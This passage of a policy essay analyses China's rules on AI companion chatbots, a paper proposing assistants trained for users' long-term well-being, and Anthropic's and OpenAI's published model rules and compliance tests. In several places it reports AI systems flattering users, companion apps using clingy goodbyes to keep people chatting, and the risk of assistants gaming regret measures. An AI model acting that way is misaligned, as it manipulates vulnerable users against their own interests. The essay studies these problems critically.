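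City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, has translated all 32 articles of the final text. Comparing it with the draft shows how much changed.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Measures in force |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions and dependence | Assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and intervene in extreme cases | Be able to warn of excessive dependence, and respond to signs of dependence or distress when found |
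| Long use | After two hours, a pop-up telling the user to pause | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time |
| Threats of suicide | A human takes over the chat and the company alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The company helps and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Who must name a contact | Minors and older people | Everyone |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
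| Older people | No chatbots that imitate their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and answers to requests for help |
| Training on chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Users at serious risk | Restrict or end their service and report to the authorities | No such duty to report |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

### Which chatbots the measures cover

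The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide the public with "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude customer service, factual questions, office work, education and research, unless these involve such interaction. The draft listed no exclusions and did not require the interaction to be sustained.

The rules can cover a product whatever its label. Mondaq's guide for companies, *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, suggests looking for a stable persona, memory that carries a relationship from one conversation to the next, and emotional support as the main purpose. By that test, the rules could cover a "work assistant" that remembers an employee's moods and expresses feelings of its own.

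If the widow lived in Nanjing, the measures would cover a companion app she used. They might also cover her ordinary assistant if it had the memory and warmth she values, such as remembering her husband's stories and greeting her each night as an old friend. They probably wouldn't apply to a foreign company's chatbot, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

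### What companies must do about dependence

Article 8 forbids companies to please users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. It isn't clear whether these are separate offences. City-Yuwa's translation treats the flattery as the cause of the dependence, which would make the ban narrower. On the narrowest reading, a regulator would have to show that the widow's chatbot had damaged her relationship with, say, her daughter, while on the broadest, showing that it had flattered her excessively might be enough.

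Article 10 forbids companies from aiming to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence through the service. Such aims are hard to prove because any company can say it meant to comfort people.

When a company finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence, it must remind the user, by a pop-up or similarly noticeable means, that AI wrote the replies. The measures don't require the company to end the relationship. This mild reminder may do little for the widow, who already knows she is writing to software. The measures also don't define excessive dependence. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the lack of measurable thresholds is the hardest part of putting the measures into practice.

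The two-hour reminder is at least definite. The full text applies it to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' summary suggests that it applies only to users who seem dependent. If the widow wrote to the chatbot for ninety minutes a night, she would spend 45 hours a month with it and never see the reminder, while someone who played out a long story on a single day would get one.

The rule on leaving is much better. Companies must offer an easy way to leave, stop promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, and not keep her there by continuing the conversation. The draft banned obstruction in general terms, but the final text specifically bans the tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found on five popular companion apps. If "I'm off to bed" counts as a request to leave, a reply that begins "One more thing" breaks the rule. Inspectors can check compliance by posing as users,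 as the researchers did.

### Emergencies, children and older people

Companies must identify risks to users' safety promptly while protecting their privacy. If they find someone in extreme distress, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. This rule could serve the widow badly, because grief is often extreme without being an emergency, and she may not want to hear about helplines every time she cries.

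If a user shows clear signs of being suicidal or of another threat to her life, the company running the chatbot must step in and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. It must do the same if she is suffering a major financial loss. The second duty could protect a widow's savings from a swindler, but her daughter might learn about the loss before the widow was ready to tell her.

Everyone must therefore name a contact when they join, though the loneliest users may have nobody to name. The widow can choose the person, which is better than the company choosing for her. But the measures don't give her a say in what triggers the call, so the arrangement is a poor substitute for instructions she could give while well.

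The final text is stricter about minors than the draft. It bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, and requires a parent's or guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other human-like service. Companies must detect minors and switch them to a special mode. Guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. Even an overview could be risky for a fifteen-year-old with a hostile father.

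The final text is looser than the draft for older people. The draft would have banned companies from imitating an older user's relatives or other particular people in her life, so the widow could not have had a chatbot that spoke like her husband, though a bereaved woman of thirty could have. The regulator was right to drop this ban, because age is a poor measure of how such an imitation would affect someone. But the remaining duties would hardly help a widow who could not stop talking to the chatbot.

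The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise the measures for using too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding users' mental condition as a criterion. This would identify vulnerable people more accurately, but it would require companies to find out which users were depressed.

### Training data and fines

Companies may not give users' conversations to third parties unless the law provides for it or the person with rights over the data explicitly agrees. Users can copy and delete their chat history. The draft would have barred companies from training models on any conversation without separate consent. The final version requires that consent only for sensitive personal information, which under China's general privacy law includes medical records, financial accounts and religious belief. A message such as "You're the only one I talk to" may not qualify,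 although a company could learn a lot from such messages about how to keep lonely people talking.

Companies that refuse to correct a violation, or commit a serious one, face an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. These fines are negligible for ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The more serious threats are that the regulator can stop a service and that app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

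### What companies did

Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen used to let users create "agents", chatbots with a name, a character and a manner of speaking. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, describes how both withdrew them. On the night of 3 July, Doubao told users that agents would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Their data would stay available in the app until 15 October. The next morning, Qwen announced that it would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agents on 15 July, after which users could not open their old conversations. The measures require advance notice when a service ends but set no minimum period, and some Qwen users got six days' notice.

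The measures did not require this, and adults in China may still have a virtual partner. Zhang thinks the platforms closed the whole feature because they had too many agents to check one by one and feared that some offered as tools had become companions. ByteDance did not leave the business entirely. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

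China News Weekly spoke to users who lost their agents. One of them, Yang Shuming, had lost her boyfriend in a car crash in late June. She built an agent with a clone of his voice and details of his character, his history and their memories, hoping it would help her through her grief. Four days after she finished it, the notice arrived, and she felt she had lost him again. Nobody can say whether the agent would have helped her or kept her from recovering, but the company took it away without finding out, at about the worst time for her.

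The authorities began acting before the measures took effect. Southern Metropolis Daily reported in the spring that several companion apps had sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip. By late May, officials in Hangzhou had ordered one of them, EchoMe, off the app stores to correct its faults, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another, MoMood, suspended its own service. A commentator told the newspaper that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 agents. On 20 July the national regulator announced a campaign against AI characters with bad personas and vulgar or suggestive content. Nearly all of these actions concerned sexual content and weak age checks, which officials can find by opening an app. It is much harder for them to find an adult who seems content but has stopped seeing her friends.

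### Protection that depends on surveillance

To notice that the widow is becoming dependent, a company would have to track how often and how late she writes, whether she still mentions the choir, and how she reacts when the chatbot is unavailable. Suppose its software turns this into a score from 0 to 100, and hers rises from 40 to 75 over the winter. The safety staff could use the score to decide when to send a reminder, but the sales staff could also use it to estimate when she would pay the most to keep the chatbot.

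The draft would have required companies to make such an assessment. The final text drops this explicit requirement, and several obligations begin only when a company "discovers" a problem, which by itself would give companies a reason not to look. But companies must still be able to warn of excessive dependence. They must also send the regulator a safety assessment when they launch a service or reach a million registered users, and it has to cover how they recognise and handle users in extreme situations. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, says explicitly that platforms must detect emotional distress. A careful company will therefore conclude that it has to monitor users for signs of distress and dependence.

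The measures forbid manipulation, but they don't require a company to use its estimate of a user's dependence only to protect that user. China's privacy law requires a clear purpose for using personal data, though a company can try to define its purposes broadly. The rules on sharing data don't help, because the company that has the estimate also has the most to gain from using it.

### The argument for the measures

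The strongest reason for regulation is that a company can profit from a user's dependence, and one user can't bargain with it. The widow can't change terms she dislikes or ask for a version of the chatbot that doesn't cling when she says goodbye. Even a well-meaning company may not be able to help her much, because it will lose customers if it drops such tactics and its rivals keep them. A rule that binds all companies removes that disadvantage. Chen Liang, a law professor quoted by the Economic Information Daily, expects the measures to push companies away from seeking the greatest possible hold on users.

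Many people in China also seem to turn to AI before they turn to each other. *‘AI 연인’과 사랑에 빠진 中 청년들…정부가 강제 이별시킨다*, a report in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보, cites a survey of about 8,500 minors in which more than 20 per cent said they wanted to talk only to AI. In another survey, 56 per cent of respondents chose AI as a confidant for their worries and 14.4 per cent chose a person. Neither survey shows that chatbots caused the preference, and some respondents may have had nobody worth confiding in.

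### The argument against them

Critics can object first that the measures could help the state learn what users tell chatbots. The measures don't require companies to hand over lonely users' chats, and dropping the draft's duty to report users at serious risk was an improvement. But companies must keep logs and cooperate with inspections, the police are among the enforcers, and the limits on sharing don't apply where another law provides for it. If a company records who is desperate or in love, officials may one day demand those records, and users who suspect this may stop confiding.

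The measures also write one view of healthy attachment into law. They treat replacing social contact as wrong in itself, even if the user has thought about the relationship with the chatbot and endorses it. Some people are replacing human relationships that harm them. Article 8 forbids both inducing dependence and content contrary to "socialist core values". If the widow blames local officials for her husband's death, a cautious company may have her chatbot change the subject when she most wants someone to listen.

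People also lost comfort in July. The rules as written are mostly soft paternalism toward adults, but in practice vague duties and the threat of closure led companies to choose for them.

These objections are strongest against judging individual users, and the argument about bargaining power mainly supports regulating products. A state can ban clingy goodbyes, require copies of chats and set a minimum notice period without anyone estimating the widow's state of mind. It could also require companies to test features such as a daily greeting on volunteers, much as Kirk and colleagues tested warmth, and to report the effects. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability also applies to what a system does and doesn't require a company to score its users.

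Emergencies are different because nobody can respond to a suicide threat without reading it. But noticing one doesn't require months of records about whom the widow misses. If she wants a warning that she is becoming too dependent, she could turn one on, see the estimate herself and delete it. The law would forbid the company to use the estimate for anything else.

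## Assistants trained for long-term well-being

A government can forbid a company to make its chatbot cling to users, but the company still has to decide what to train the chatbot to do. Most companies train their models to write what people like best. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong aim for an assistant that people consult about their relationships, habits and hard decisions. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained to serve users' long-term well-being.

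The paper is an argument, and its authors have not built or tested such a mode.

### Why approval rewards flattery

Companies usually train a language model partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, software learns to give every reply a score, r, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

comes close to the share of raters who prefer reply A to reply B. If 73 per cent prefer A, its score is one point higher. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to write replies with high scores. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback.

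Training on raters' scores works well when a rater can judge a reply immediately, for instance by running code. If the reply is advice about a family quarrel, the rater can tell how it feels to read but not how the quarrel will end, so the outcome doesn't affect the score. Most people enjoy agreement, so the scores favour flattery. Anderson and colleagues add that companies also track how long people stay and whether they return, and these figures favour flattery too.

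In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published rules. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to *SpecEval* (2025), the company blamed the way it had weighted its feedback signals but disclosed little about how it had tested the model's behaviour.

Anderson and colleagues want training to separate comfort from endorsement. If the widow has quarrelled with her daughter, "That sounds like a miserable evening" comforts her, while "Your daughter is being selfish" also takes her side. A rater may like both replies equally, in which case training on the scores won't favor the one that only comforts her.

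### When, who and how

A company that trains an assistant for well-being has to choose when to measure it, whose well-being counts, and how the assistant should behave towards the user. Anderson and colleagues argue that training on approval already settles these questions without anyone considering them. Such training measures success at the end of each reply, counts only the user, and teaches the assistant to comply unless a safety rule forbids it.

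They would judge an assistant by what happens days or weeks later, such as whether the user regrets a decision or has made progress towards a goal. They would also consider the effects on people outside the conversation, such as the widow's daughter, who never gets to rate the reply that calls her selfish. The company should also check whether its model flatters some groups of users and challenges others.

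The paper proposes three roles for the assistant, which the user can choose between: a concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the request through with her, and a coach challenges her. If the widow wants to write to her daughter to cancel a visit, the concierge writes the message. The collaborator asks what she wants her daughter to understand and suggests two versions. The coach reminds her that last week she wished for more visits, asks whether something has changed, and writes the message if she still wants it. In every role, she can overrule the assistant, and when it disagrees with her, it must give a short reason based on her own goals or on evidence.

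The coach is useful because it can tell users things they don't want to hear. Anderson and colleagues compare it to a therapist, a mentor, and a parent who won't give a child sweets on demand. The parent is a bad comparison for a paper meant to avoid paternalism, since refusing a child sweets is a standard example of it. The therapist is a better one, because a client chooses the therapist and can leave.

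### Ten weeks of reassurance

In one of the paper's examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romance with mixed signals. The assistant tells her the other person is probably just busy and she shouldn't overthink it. Anderson and colleagues say that repeating this answer for weeks is harmful because it can delay an honest look at the situation, even though the answer isn't wrong on its own.

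Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose she likes a colleague, and at the start it is an even bet whether he likes her. Every week he answers her late and without much warmth, which is 1.5 times as likely if he isn't interested as if he is. After n weeks, the chance that he is interested is

1 / (1 + 1.5^n)

This chance is 40 per cent after one week, 12 per cent after five and 2 per cent after ten. In real life it would fall more slowly, because a man who answers late once may habitually answer late. But an assistant that treats each week's question as the first would put the chance at 40 per cent every time, so "he's probably busy" would sound as reasonable in week ten as in week one.

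She would probably rate all ten answers highly, and so would a stranger who saw only one of them. But she has lost ten weeks in which she could have asked him or met someone else, and comparing two replies can't show that loss.

In week five, the assistant would do better to say that not knowing must be hard, point out that he has now been slow five weeks in a row, and suggest that she think about what she would tell a friend in her place. It shouldn't tell her that he doesn't like her, since it has heard only her side.

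### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal that could reward the better answer.

The easiest way to train an assistant for long-term well-being is to score individual replies for behaviors that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's point of view, and comforting them without endorsing what they say. Researchers would first have to show that replies with these behaviors lead to better outcomes.

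A more expensive method uses a second model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out. If V is its prediction, each reply earns an extra reward of

V(after the reply) − V(before the reply)

Over the whole conversation, these rewards add up to V(end) − V(start), because the intermediate predictions cancel out. A soothing reply that raises the prediction in week three adds nothing to the total if the prediction drops back in week four. This is a simple form of potential-based shaping. Anderson and colleagues point out that it helps spread a distant reward over many replies, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

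The most demanding method compares users' whole histories with the assistant and gives higher rewards to those that end in clarity or little regret than to those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The company would have to ask users about the outcome days or weeks later.

Training an assistant to reduce regret is risky because it could persuade her afterwards that the ten weeks were worth it instead of helping her face the facts in week five. Such persuasion would be social reward hacking over a longer period. Whether she asked the colleague is harder to fake, but using that as the training signal assumes that she should have asked him.

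The effects may also be small. Kirk and colleagues' best estimate was that a month of warmth changed social health by 0.05 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/d² people in each, which is 400 per group if d is 0.2 but 6,400 if d is 0.05. OpenAI could easily find that many volunteers, but a small company could not. Such a trial would show which version of a model was better for people on average, but not which of the several hundred messages a user received from it had helped.

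### Four objections

Anderson and colleagues consider the view that training on preferences is still the best default, because most people want a pleasant assistant that does as they ask and may find one that looks after their well-being intrusive. They reply that they don't want to replace the default. This is a good answer for people who use chatbots to write code. But many users never change a default, so most people who confide in a chatbot would keep talking to the version trained to please them.

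Another objection is that measuring long-term well-being is difficult and invades privacy. The paper acknowledges the difficulty but responds that companies already train on measures such as engagement, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but doesn't make the new measurements reliable or private. The people who answer a survey after six weeks may also differ from those who have left. The paper proposes that the mode watch for repeated requests for reassurance, rising distress, lost sleep and growing dependence. That would produce the same kind of record as a dependence score under China's rules, so the company should have to keep it away from its sales staff.

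Some people think that better product design is enough without changing the model's training, and for some problems it is. A button that closes the app without a reply prevents a clingy goodbye, however the company trained the model. But Anderson and colleagues expect training for approval to keep undermining any rules that designers put around the model. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long conversations, and in Kirk and colleagues' tests, written instructions changed one model's warmth much less than a steering vector changed another's.

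The remaining objection is that any assistant trained for well-being imposes somebody's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement, and can overrule the assistant or switch the mode off. They admit that labels and defaults could still steer people, and call for audits of these too. For a healthy adult who has read a clear description, this mostly answers the charge of paternalism, because she has chosen the help and can end it, as she could with a coach she had hired.

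### Opting in while unwell

For someone who is ill, the answer depends on when she chose the mode. Suppose a woman with recurrent depression switches on the coach in a good month. When her depression returns, she finds its questions unbearable and goes back to the concierge. The paper's proposal allows this, so she loses the coach when she needs it most. If the company refused to let her switch, she could reasonably call that paternalism. One compromise would be a delay of a day or two that she had agreed to while well, like other instructions people give before a crisis.

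Now suppose she is already depressed when she first sees the menu, and picks the coach because she thinks she deserves to be told off. She has opted in, but largely because of her illness. The assistant would have to notice this and be gentler than she asked it to be, which means overriding her choice of role.

Many people would never opt in. Allan Brooks thought he was making a great discovery, and had no reason to look for a mode that would question it. Anderson and colleagues justify their proposal partly with reports of people who ended up in hospital or jail after relying more and more on a chatbot for weeks. They might answer that illness is outside their subject, because they say they use "well-being" in a broad, non-clinical sense, but those reports would weaken that answer.

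Requiring users to opt in protects them from unwanted coaching, but it does little for those who are too unwell to decide well or who never see the choice. They need some protection whether or not they opt in. Refusing to confirm a delusion takes no option away from users, so the company doesn't need them to opt in first.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Two companies have published detailed rules for how their ordinary assistants should treat users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave and whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. The table uses the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, and the company's later description of its commitments in *Inside our approach to the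 Model Spec* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as to what she asks for | Assume a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness and truth; push back politely if a request seems to go against her interests |
| Reliance | Accept reliance that she would endorse on reflection; don't encourage other kinds | Serve her benefit, not revenue or time on the site that does her no good |
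| Autonomy | Voice concern, then respect her decisions about her own life | Respect her final decision; never act outside what she has agreed to, even for her own good |
| Moralising | Don't lecture her when she hasn't asked for ethical guidance | Don't demand a moral justification; help with a business plan for a tobacco company, for example |

OpenAI's release notes for the October version also describe a new section that tells the model to respect users' real-world ties and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

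The two sets of rules have much in common, but they differ on why the assistant should care about people's well-being. Anthropic wants Claude's help to come from care for the user. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. It worries that if it trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on its view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everybody. OpenAI's rules therefore address well-being largely through assumptions about what the user wants, and her instructions can override them.

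Suppose the widow tells her assistant to stop mentioning other people. A model following OpenAI's approach would normally obey, within the safety rules. A model following Anthropic's should respect her wishes too, but Anthropic also says that when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can show that it cares about that person having other support. Claude may then tactfully return to the subject, or it may nag her, which Anthropic also warns against. Anthropic leaves the balance to the model's judgement, but concedes that clear rules would be more predictable and make violations easier to spot.

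OpenAI also makes such judgements. Its model has to infer a user's best interests before it can push back, and assuming that people prefer self-actualisation is already a view of what they should want. A critic in Lawfare makes a similar point about Anthropic, arguing that its values are typical of rich Western societies because they start from the independent individual. A widow who has always let her family make the big decisions might not want an assistant that keeps asking what she herself would like.

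Both companies also address comforting untruths. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can say that things look clearer in hindsight and that the grief shows how much they cared. OpenAI approves an answer about the tooth fairy that neither confirms nor denies that she exists, since a child may be listening. Under either approach, an assistant should not promise the retired judge that her mother is coming tomorrow.

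Companion apps often run on another company's model. Anthropic lists protections that the businesses building on its model can't switch off. By default, Claude must not manipulate users against their own interests, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or withhold emergency information when a life is at risk. OpenAI also has rules that no developer can override, but it applies some of its commitments, such as openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, only to its own products. It encourages other developers to follow these commitments but doesn't require them to.

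### Reflective endorsement

Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, a version of what philosophers call reflective endorsement. In Anthropic's example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and her reliance is fine unless she has said she wants to become a better programmer. The test is attractive because two people with the same habit can get different answers, depending on their values.

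This standard is harder to apply to the widow. It depends on whether she would approve of her nightly conversations if she understood their effect on the rest of her life and thought it over. She hasn't done that thinking, so the assistant has to predict her answer, and it may base its prediction more on what people like her usually say than on anything about her. It could ask her, but a woman who writes at midnight for company may not want to discuss her habits.

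Asking also doesn't solve the problem that the assistant has influenced the person who answers. After a year of nightly talk, she may sincerely say that she has thought about it and prefers the chatbot to the choir. Her answer would be the same whether a good friendship led her to that view or the chatbot slowly made other people seem like hard work.

Asking instead whether she would have approved at the start, had she known how she would change, could rule out good changes, because people also change for the better in ways they would have rejected beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, can't be judged properly in advance because they alter what a person cares about. The widow's first winter alone may be one of them. It would be safer to want her approval both before and after, and to check that she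 changed her mind for reasons she can give.

The company also has an interest in the answer, because it keeps a subscriber if she approves. It decides when to ask and how to word the question. Asking "Are you happy with our chats?" just after a warm conversation will get more approval than asking "Is there anything you've stopped doing since you began?" on a Tuesday morning. These choices can tilt the result in the company's favour even if no one lies, so someone outside the company should write the question and publish the answers.

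The test also excludes people who can't reflect in the way it requires, such as the judge with advanced dementia. It protects people's autonomy better than their needs, since someone can think carefully and still endorse a life that is harming her.

Given these faults, the test works better for stopping reliance than for permitting it. If the widow says she wishes she wrote less, the company has little excuse for encouraging her to write more. If she says she is content, that counts in favour of not interfering, but it doesn't entitle the company to deepen her attachment.

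### What else an assistant could aim at

The woman who is waiting for her colleague can also be used to compare other aims.

| Aim | What the assistant would do for her | What it would have to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Give her the reassurance she asks for | What she asked | She gets the same comfort for ten weeks |
| Informed preferences | Tell her what she would want to hear if she knew the facts | How she would choose if she were better informed | It puts its own guess in place of her wishes |
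| Basic needs | Step in if the waiting harms her, for example if she stops sleeping | Whether she is coming to harm | It ignores ordinary unhappiness, or finds harm everywhere |
| Capabilities | Help her become able to ask him, or to meet other people, and leave the choice to her | Which options are really open to her | It teaches her things she would rather leave to others |

Following a user's stated preferences requires the least guessing and is the right aim for most requests. For example, someone who asks for a shorter letter should get one.

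In the economist John Harsanyi's well-known account of informed preferences, a person's true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Few people meet these conditions late at night. One difficulty with the account is that a perfectly informed widow wouldn't need advice. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this by asking what her informed self would want her actual self to want. But answering that still requires a prediction about someone who doesn't exist, so his approach has the same weaknesses as reflective endorsement.

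Users' needs are a better guide to when an assistant should interrupt than to how it should behave in general. An assistant that interrupts only when serious harm is at stake will rarely step in, and will usually have a good reason when it does. If it stepped in whenever a user fell short of flourishing, it would interrupt almost constantly. "Positive Alignment" (2026), by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, runs this risk because it makes human flourishing the aim of AI, as does any well-being mode whose maker sets the target that high. Anderson and colleagues partly avoid the risk by making the mode optional.

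London and Heidari measure help by the lives a person is really able to lead, which leads to a different answer. Ten weeks of reassurance add nothing to what the woman can do, and may mean she misses a chance with someone else. Helping her work out how to ask her colleague to dinner gives her one more real option, and she can still decide to wait. This approach doesn't require judging whether the romance is good for her. London and Heidari also require that help serve projects that matter to the person. Without that condition, the aim of widening people's options would favour teaching everybody to write their own code.

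An assistant might also do people the most good without aiming at their well-being. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two routes. An assistant could optimise directly for well-being, or it could help people solve problems and make plans, which might improve their well-being indirectly. The indirect route has a big advantage for vulnerable users, because an assistant can help the widow with her husband's pension without estimating her mood. Kirk and colleagues' trial slightly supports this route, since people who discussed politics finished with marginally better emotional health than those who discussed their feelings. But the indirect route doesn't settle how the assistant should reply when the widow writes that nobody would notice if she were gone.

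In most conversations, it seems right for an assistant to do what people ask unless that would cause serious harm. But the longer someone uses an assistant for company or advice, the more its maker should also check whether that person has become more or less capable.

### Whether the models meet these aims

OpenAI has published a direct test of whether its models follow its rules, the Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was at least 6.

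| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously, although part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. The two-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance with so few prompts. The grader is also OpenAI's own model, and the best result came from grading its own answers. Guo and Wolfe say the prompts are simple everyday ones, that they have yet to add longer conversations, and that the totals don't reflect how much each rule matters. A model could fail every test about reliance and still get a good total.

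Anthropic says that Claude might not always follow its constitution, and that the reports published with new models, called system cards, describe where their behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended. In December 2025 it reported the results of tests on suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86 per cent of longer conversations, compared with 56 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. So the problem of long conversations affects Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, and a company that tested only single messages would miss most of it.

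Outsiders have checked some companies' models. *SpecEval* audited 16 models against their makers' published rules. It used each company's own models as judges, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy a judge from the same company. Compliance varied between companies by up to 20 per cent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. These checks make it harder for a company to grade itself generously, but they also measure only what models write, not how it affects the people who read it.

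In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan asks companies to report results for every behaviour they promise, keep measuring after release, and publish serious violations where people can find them. He notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specifications for their models' behaviour when he wrote. He also warns that under his proposal, companies that have to prove they keep their promises may make them vaguer or drop the ones that are hard to keep. A rule about the kind of reliance someone would endorse on reflection is harder to test than "Never produce sexual content about minors".

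No company seems to have published evidence that its assistant improves users' lives over months, as a promise of long-term flourishing implies. MIT and OpenAI's trial came closer than most because it measured loneliness and dependence over four weeks, but everyone in it used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison. A company could randomly divide volunteers into three groups, offering one the well-being mode, leaving another with the ordinary assistant and asking the third to use neither for a while. It would also need to follow up people who stopped using the product, because some may have stopped when their lives improved, such as a widow who went back to her choir.
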